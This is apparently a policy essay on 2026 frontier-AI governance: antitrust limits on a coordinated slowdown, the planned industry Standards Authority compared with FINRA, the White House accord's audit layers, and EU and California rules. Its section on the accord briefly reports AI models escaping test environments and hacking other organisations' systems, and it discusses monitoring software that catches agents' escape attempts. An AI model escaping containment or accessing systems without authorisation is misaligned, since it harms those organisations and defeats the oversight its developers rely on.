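The same concern might help explain why the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. If sixteen competitors had agreed to stop at the same level of capability, they would have come much closer to a joint limit on output. The reason given in the Seoul text was the state of the science, and there is no direct evidence that antitrust lawyers influenced the text.

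Antitrust law cannot explain most of the vagueness in the earlier commitments, though. A promise to have a named laboratory test each model for thirty days would be far more exact than one to develop a "red-teaming regime", and courts would probably judge it under the rule of reason. A promise to run an insider-threat programme to a published security standard doesn't reduce anyone's output. Each company could also publish exact limits that it had chosen alone, as Anthropic did in its old policy. Companies can reasonably cite antitrust law for not setting a joint date on which to stop, but it is a poor excuse for not saying who will check their security.

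Vagueness did not keep the companies from being sued. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers brought a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. According to Stan, the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no leaked emails or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made the agreement entirely "in public".

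The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the response to it as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

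These are allegations, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies did more than express support for the same idea. The lack of definite terms should help the defendants on that point. But the case also gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing a slowdown, even in general language.

### Do companies overstate the danger?

Much safety cooperation carries little antitrust risk. Developers can test each other's released models, publish safety research and help an independent body write standards without agreeing to sell less. Congress has also protected some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information. Felstead sees some merit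 in the argument that the exemption already covers some research sharing between AI developers.

The antitrust risk rises when companies share plans for unreleased models, because rivals could use the information to coordinate launches. The risk is highest when companies agree to hold back a release.

Felstead's two 2026 articles cite no case in which the government prosecuted AI developers for cooperating on safety. In the closest precedent they discuss, the engineers' case, the government sued an association over a ban on price competition that the association defended on safety grounds. The class action against the four developers is a private suit.

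OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that the fear of antitrust law has limits. Altman announced that the company wouldn't wait for an exemption, and he probably wouldn't have done so if its lawyers had believed that any discussion of pacing was likely to be illegal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further in its summary, which calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Developers would certainly benefit from a broad exemption, since it could let them all spend less on the race without losing ground to each other. But Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, and the companies' willingness to talk without one doesn't show that they could safely sign a binding pause.

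A company can also be right to worry about a lawsuit it would probably win, because a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can recover three times the actual loss. If a court found that a pause had cost customers $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. Even a 5% chance of that outcome is an expected loss of $300 million, before legal fees. The case could take years and attract further class actions. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials chose not to.

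These costs are a good reason for caution about a joint pause, but a much weaker reason to avoid joint safety tests or common reporting standards, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that either had harmed customers.

### Guidance, exemptions or a legal duty

Companies used to have more official guidance. In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to cause harm. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected current law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the trade commission, dissented.

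The withdrawal didn't change the Sherman Act, but it removed the document that a cautious lawyer would have consulted first. In 2026, the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. Felstead wants any new guidelines to specify when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department views a particular proposed plan.

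Most antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of specialists opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. If so, the agencies could promise not to bring cases over a pause, but they couldn't make it legal, and consumers and states could still sue.

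An exemption from Congress would protect companies better. The joint-research law excludes agreements that restrict output, and Felstead suggests amending it to allow those with a demonstrable link to reducing risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. The same law can limit damages to the actual loss, which would cut the expected cost in the earlier example from $300 million to $100 million. Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about dangerous AI models, as it has for cybersecurity information, though this would help with warnings more than with pauses.

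Such an exemption would also push companies to word their commitments precisely, because to qualify they would have to show which danger justified the restriction, how long it would last and what would end it. Writing those terms down currently increases their legal risk, but Felstead's amendment would make it a condition of protection.

A legal duty to stop would be simpler still. Felstead explains that a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. One of the Chamber's specialists also argued that the government should regulate developers in advance, because they had already shown that they lack the right incentives. But Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass such a law.

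None of these changes to American law would bind a Chinese developer. Lifland thinks making AI very safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei is more optimistic about what democratic countries can do on their own. Anthropic's offer in June was closer to Lifland's position, since it depended on developers in several countries stopping and being able to check one another.

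## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Nobody outside the companies has a clear duty to check most of the promises they have made together. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could fill part of that gap. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, run by the industry, that would set rules for its members and perhaps discipline them. The original idea included a government supervisor, but the reported plan does not.

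### From a public proposal to a private plan

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The same month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight.

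Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, took up the idea on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

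Rivals quickly praised the proposal. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the new body too.

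Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported on 27 August that it had stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributed this to a lack of support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, pointed to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations could be right, since *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had called President Trump about the proposed regulator. The White House then reportedly told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

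On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on the authority, and on 24 September The Information reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Days later several developers joined the White House in a separate voluntary accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described that accord as a path toward self-regulation.

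### What the companies have confirmed

Most of what is known about the Authority comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The United States should set up a standards body modelled on FINRA | Hassabis, in his own essay |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on that idea | OpenAI |
| Their work had been going on for several weeks by 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane |
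| The body's name, launch date and independence from government | Unnamed sources |
| What the body would do | Unnamed sources |
| Who might lead it | Unnamed sources |

OpenAI said the work grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to questions about Lehane's remarks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks are well established, but the details could easily have changed since September. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

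The names are the least certain part. Those under discussion reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. But 李 noted that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list.

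Two possible scientific advisers would raise questions about independence. Beth Barnes founded METR, which might want the Authority's certification as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Few people understand this work well, and many of them have such ties, so the Authority would need strict rules on recusal.

### What the Authority would do

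The reports give the Authority four tasks:

1. Support outside testing of models before developers release them.
2. Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
3. Turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
4. Set the qualifications that independent auditors of models and laboratories must have.

The third of these would do the most to reduce vague wording. In 2023, for example, companies promised the White House that they would keep unreleased model weights in an "appropriately secure environment". A standard could specify which attackers the environment has to withstand and how an auditor should test it.

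The New York lease case suggests that a customer could more easily enforce a developer's promise of testing if the contract referred to the Authority's published standard. A developer that falsely told the public it met the standard might also face a claim for deception.

However, if the founders define "appropriately secure" as whatever they already do, the promise will become precise without requiring them to change anything. Outsiders could then show that a company had broken the standard, but few companies would ever break it.

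For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a useful incident rule would likewise specify how soon the developer must report it, whether the developer must warn the victim as well as the Authority, and whether it must report earlier near misses.

Certifying auditors would help a buyer or a government tell a serious audit from a superficial one. But it wouldn't settle who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if it is well qualified.

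### How FINRA gets brokers to obey

FINRA is a private non-profit that brokerage firms fund through membership fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in securities and watches the market daily for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

The Standards Authority's power depends on the government. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that Congress has used supervised self-regulation in several technical fields, including futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. American constitutional law does not let a private body make binding rules alone, so a government agency has to approve them. For FINRA, that agency is the SEC, which can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules. Rules approved this way bind FINRA's members with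 the force of law.

When FINRA suspects that a brokerage has broken a rule, its staff investigate, and if the firm contests their findings, FINRA decides the case. It can fine the firm or expel it, and an expelled firm loses access to the market it depends on. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Most brokers cannot avoid FINRA's discipline by resigning, because taking part in FINRA is "practically indispensable" for them (Cato Institute, 2026).

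FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A governor counts as independent only if they have no material business relationship with a member firm. Over time, the SEC has tightened its control. The Cato Institute described the agency as having moved from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room".

Even with this backing, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites a study by the consultancy SLCG of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, though SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label.

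### How the plan compares

The reported plan keeps FINRA's industry leadership but leaves out most of what makes brokers obey.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law | A body that the United States would establish | None reported |
| Who must belong? | Most brokers, in practice | Nobody at first; later, frontier models would have to pass its tests | Undecided |
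| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Not reported |
| Who governs? | 12 public and 10 industry governors | A board with an independent majority | Candidates for top posts only |
| Who checks members? | FINRA's staff | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Certified auditors, and perhaps the Authority |
| What follows a breach? | Fines or expulsion | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |
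| Who supervises? | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody |

Without a law requiring membership, expulsion would be a weaker threat to AI developers than it is to brokers. Suppose a safety rule would delay a new model by six weeks and cost its developer $300 million in sales. A $5 million fine wouldn't persuade a company that cared only about money. A broker in the same position would still comply if it feared expulsion, because it could lose its whole business. An AI developer could leave the Authority, release the model and keep every customer that didn't insist on membership.

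The Authority's members could still have reasons to comply. They could sign contracts that set penalties for violations, and large customers or insurers could demand the Authority's certificate. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from developers that follow standards approved by the government's testing centre. That would make membership valuable before Congress passed any law, but it would also give the government a role again.

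A supervisor also gives a self-regulator a reason to keep working, by credibly threatening to write the rules itself if the self-regulator stops. Thomas argues that an industry body left alone would serve its members best by writing one acceptable set of rules and stopping there. The Authority would face only a weaker threat, that Congress might act after another serious incident.

### What the planners had not settled

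Membership was still open in September. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. According to 李, the standards could later cover their models if those models became capable enough. It is unclear whether these developers could vote on the standards, or what would happen if they refused to follow them.

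The answer depends partly on what counts as a frontier model. Hassabis would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks chosen by the standards body. Thomas would start with any developer that has trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and later replace this threshold with a test of capability. The right benchmark could identify a small, dangerous model that fell below the computing threshold.

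Thomas would have the government supervisor set the threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Under the reported plan, the Authority would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Its three founders could therefore have a large say in which competitors' models must be evaluated.

Stan found that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. It is unclear from the reports whether it could fine a member, publish a failed audit or delay a release. Publishing failures would be easy and would at least let customers and governments respond. Delaying releases would do more for safety, but competitors that agreed to obey such delays could face antitrust problems.

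The planners had also not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add to its existing tests. CAISI had also been unstable, losing its director in July after about three months.

A sensible division would leave tests that need classified information to CAISI, since staff need security clearances to examine some cyber and biological dangers. The Authority could concentrate on security practices, incident reports and auditing. But a developer might then pass the Authority's audit and fail CAISI's tests, and with no legal duty to pass either, it could advertise the better result.

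### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CIO that "self-regulation is not viable" because of conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticized Google's June plan on the grounds that a company proposing rules also helps define which problems count. Developers could, for example, write strict rules about biological weapons while leaving others to address harms closer to their everyday business.

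Thomas replies that good design can limit this. Independent governors should outnumber those from the industry, and rivals will often want each other scrutinised because each finds different rules expensive. This argument is a good defence of a supervised body with an independent board, but it is much weaker as a defence of the reported plan, which has no supervisor and, so far, no published rules for choosing its board.

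Independence from government does have one advantage, protection from political turnover. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so a federal AI regulator could change direction after every election. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The administration that asked for the 2023 promises was gone within two years, which supports this concern. A private board could last longer, but only if its founders couldn't dismiss it either.

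When Hassabis published his essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules. He also wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and independent audits of whether companies complied. The reported plan includes auditors but no such roadmap.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere has a particular stake because it signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and three of its competitors would now decide what those commitments require in practice.

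In response, Hassabis proposed exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption would spare most start-ups the cost of testing, but it would not help a small company whose customers began to demand the certificate, or one whose next model reached the frontier after others had written the rules. The board seats are the better answer, but the reports on the Authority do not mention them.

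Others see the Authority as a substitute for action. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about a risk by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already has a mandate to "identify best practices and support standards development", which raises the question of what a second body would add.

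Supporters of the Authority can answer that the Forum doesn't certify auditors or bind its members to common rules. Government may also be too slow to do this work. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking, though it noted that a year earlier the Examiner had published a case for abolishing bodies like FINRA as unaccountable.

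The Authority's funding would be one sign of how seriously its founders take it. Hassabis thought large-scale testing would need substantial funding for computing power and technical staff. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so the Forum's entire 2025 revenue would have paid for three engineers.

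## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, five days after the first detailed reports on the planned Standards Authority, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a joint safety commitment at the White House. Each company promises to have an outsider assess its safety controls and a board committee hear the results, whereas the 2023 pledge named nobody to check on the companies.

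Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company appears in reports as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both the 2023 pledge and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

### One document with two titles

News reports use two names for the accord. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the title of the signed text as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial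 intelligence".

The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is separate from Trump's executive order of June 2026, which invites developers to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before release. That order gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

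### The corporate audit model

The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Large publicly traded American companies already handle their accounts in much the same way.

Suppose a company worries that an employee will pay fake invoices. As an internal control, it requires a second manager to approve every large payment. Its internal audit team samples past payments to check whether a second manager approved them. An outside accounting firm then tests the controls and the accounts, and the company publishes the firm's opinion in its annual report. A committee of independent directors hires the accounting firm, hears its findings and presses managers to fix any faults.

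For an AI developer, the control might be software that monitors AI agents for attempts to escape a test environment. The internal team could stage escapes to see whether the software catches them. The outside auditor would repeat the exercise or examine the team's records, and the board committee would receive both sets of results.

The financial version gets much of its force from law. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor had also been earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a public body to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms. The accord copies the four layers without any of these rules.

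By November, the accounting firm EY was advising company directors on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

### The four layers and the six questions

The September text had no deadlines. The dates in this table come from a meeting between the companies and government officials on 3 December.

| Question | Internal controls | Internal team | External auditor or evaluator | Board committee |
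|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each company | Each company | Each company | Each company's board |
| What must they do? | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking | Make sure the controls work and the company fixes problems | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work "as intended" | Oversee the other layers and make sure the company fixes problems |
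| What triggers it? | Training and deploying frontier models | The same | The same, with no event that requires a fresh audit | The same |
| By when? | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | 31 December 2026 | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for findings | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks? | The other three layers | The board committee | The board committee | Nobody |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

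The **internal controls** apply during training as well as deployment, which improves on the 2023 testing promise, which applied to major public releases. Under the wording quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, companies monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" makes these areas examples, so a company can dispute whether any other area is covered. The controls must be "robust", but the text doesn't give a way to measure robustness.

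The most specific clause says the controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this to recent disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Even in this clause, the companies promise only to have controls, so one whose model broke into a hospital's network could reply that it had controls and they failed.

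The accord also asks each company to "empower" its internal team, without specifying whether the team could halt a training run if managers disagreed with it, or only write a memo. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem but lacked the authority to make anyone act on it.

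The **board committee** is supposed to supply that authority. It oversees the people who run the controls and both sets of auditors, and it has to make sure the company fixes the problems they find. But the accord doesn't give it the power to delay a release, and its directors may not be independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

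The committee could still have legal consequences that the accord doesn't mention. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a serious risk. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people and whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. A committee that receives an auditor's written warning and does nothing would probably find it harder to defend itself than a board that never asked about the risk. Directors therefore have a reason to take the reports seriously, though managers may also want to limit what the auditor examines.

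### What an external auditor would test

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This wording makes the company's own intentions the standard.

Suppose company A designs its monitoring software to catch 95 of every 100 attempts by an agent to escape, and in the auditor's test it catches 90. Company B designs its software to catch 50, and it catches 55. Only B's controls are operating as intended, so B gets the better report even though its system is much weaker. Financial auditors deal with this problem by also asking whether a control is well designed for its purpose. An AI auditor could ask that too, but the accord doesn't require it.

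A common standard would fix this, and the companies hope that the Standards Authority will eventually write standards and certify auditors. Until then, each company can negotiate its auditor's task. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, considers this the accord's main gap. Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO* that the text doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking. It might also agree to leave out the biggest risks, and customers could then mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the omissions are visible in the text.

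The accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditor either. Since the duty falls on the company, its managers could presumably choose, although the board committee could insist on choosing the auditor itself, as audit committees choose financial auditors.

A stricter definition of independence was already available. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter responding to developers' calls for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The accord meets little of what the letter asks for:

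| Condition in the letter | In the accord |
|---|---|
| Developers do not own or govern the evaluator | "Independent", with no definition |
| The evaluator has no other significant business with the developer | Not mentioned |
| Payment does not depend on the findings | Not mentioned |
| The evaluator has full editorial control | Not mentioned |
| Several evaluators cover different risks | One auditor or evaluator is enough |
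| Methods, findings and terms of access are public | Not mentioned |

The condition about other business could be awkward for large accounting firms, which often sell consulting to technology companies, though they have long experience with the kind of work the accord describes. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's controls and records. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job. Because the accord lets a company hire "an auditor or evaluator", the company could pick an accounting firm that can confirm somebody reviewed every alert but can't tell whether a model had learned to avoid setting them off.

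Even good evaluators may struggle to keep up with AI systems, which Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. One response is to test more often. Desai cites a new service from the American accountants' institute and a partner called AIUC that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The accord never requires a second audit, so a company could audit one generation of models and then release the next two without auditing them.

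The accord's four layers were meant to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the audit findings go to the board committee, and no clause requires a company to publish them. A company could publish what the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and whether it found serious faults, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Unless companies published at least that much, outsiders would know only that an audit had taken place.

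### Why "morally binding" is weak but not empty

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He announced no means of enforcing it and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In practice, a company that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment and the displeasure of the president, who also signed the accord.

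That displeasure could hurt a developer. The Commerce Department's freeze on Anthropic's most powerful models in June showed that the administration can do such harm without a specific AI law. But the accord doesn't tie such measures to a broken promise. A company trying to stay on good terms with the White House might also put other concerns ahead of satisfying its auditor.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that models are very complex and that it is "very hard" for somebody to come in and examine them. He has a point about the difficulty, but it is an equally strong objection to the accord's third layer, which depends on an outsider examining the models.

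He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The accord is voluntary, but the commission could treat a false claim about an independent audit as deceptive, and investors might be able to sue over a statement that specific.

### Regular meetings and a possible law

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. The promise doesn't specify how often they will meet, whether anyone else will attend or whether they will publish what they agree on. They would not have to adopt any standard the meetings produced.

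The accord also doesn't ask anyone to slow down, although the White House summit followed public calls from Amodei and Sam Altman to pace development. Its starting principle is that each company is responsible for "its own technology", and each company sets up its four layers separately. This makes the accord much safer under antitrust law than a joint limit on training would be. Four of the six signatories were already defending a class action over an alleged agreement to slow down, so their lawyers had good reason to prefer this approach. However, nobody has published an account of the drafting.

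The text's only statement on legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The Biden administration was firmer in 2023, when it presented the companies' promises as a first step toward binding obligations, but Congress still didn't pass any. The prospects look no better now. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

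The signatories promised to carry out the four layers whether or not a law requires them, so they can't easily use the lack of legislation as an excuse. A future Congress would also have a structure to copy. But a law that copied the present wording would have the same gaps, and would require an audit without specifying what the auditor should measure.

### A start or a substitute

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start, not "the only thing we will ever do". Amodei also called it a start. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he repeated that AI carries "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion, but was hopeful that companies working with the president could "win safely". Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation.

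David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu interpreted this as treating the job as done. Sacks and Amodei both praised the accord, but Amodei saw it as the beginning of something stricter, while Sacks trusted it as evidence that the industry could manage its own safety.

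Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach, telling NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. An auditor's report does little to change these incentives. If fixing a fault would take two months and a rival is one month behind, the board committee faces the same pressure as the managers.

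An audit can still help when a company doesn't know about a fault, or when its managers know but its directors don't. The New York Times report suggests that the second problem does occur. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the accord was a positive step in many ways but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### What has happened since

The government set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to deal with the companies. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability".

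On 3 December, task force leaders met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

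Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, because outsiders can now tell when a company has missed a deadline. But Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The auditor could spend January planning its work, but it could also end up helping to write the standards, which would create the conflict of interest Desai warned about. The standards are also "internal", so the six companies may write six different sets.

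The White House statement also describes the auditor's job differently from the September text. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes its line that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuing work on the models themselves, which would be more demanding than a single assessment of the controls. A company that preferred the less demanding audit could cite the September text, which its chief executive signed.

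Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's membership doesn't match this group well, because its six members include Amazon and Microsoft but not Nvidia or Musk's company. Faisal also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the companies' controls are supposed to cover.

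Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Faisal identifies an auditor that any signatory has hired under the accord, or a board committee that has met to review compliance. The deadlines are still weeks away, so this doesn't show that anyone has broken a promise, and some companies may have made arrangements without announcing them. The December commitments require companies to hire an auditor but not to name it, so a company could announce in January that it had met the deadline without giving the public a way to judge whether the auditor was independent.

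## Safety promises with legal force in the European Union and California

A company that misses the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor faces no set penalty. The European Union and California ask frontier developers for similar things, including safety frameworks and incident reports, but their authorities can seek fines from companies that don't provide them. The EU relies on its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply with it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework.

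### Who wrote the EU code and who signed it

The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to identify and limit the dangers those models create, and the code explains in detail how to do that. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code with contributions from many interested groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards.

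The experts published several drafts for comment. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its chairs admitted that they had focused more on refining individual measures than on making the parts fit together. They revised the measures again for the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares that draft with what leading companies had already promised voluntarily. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

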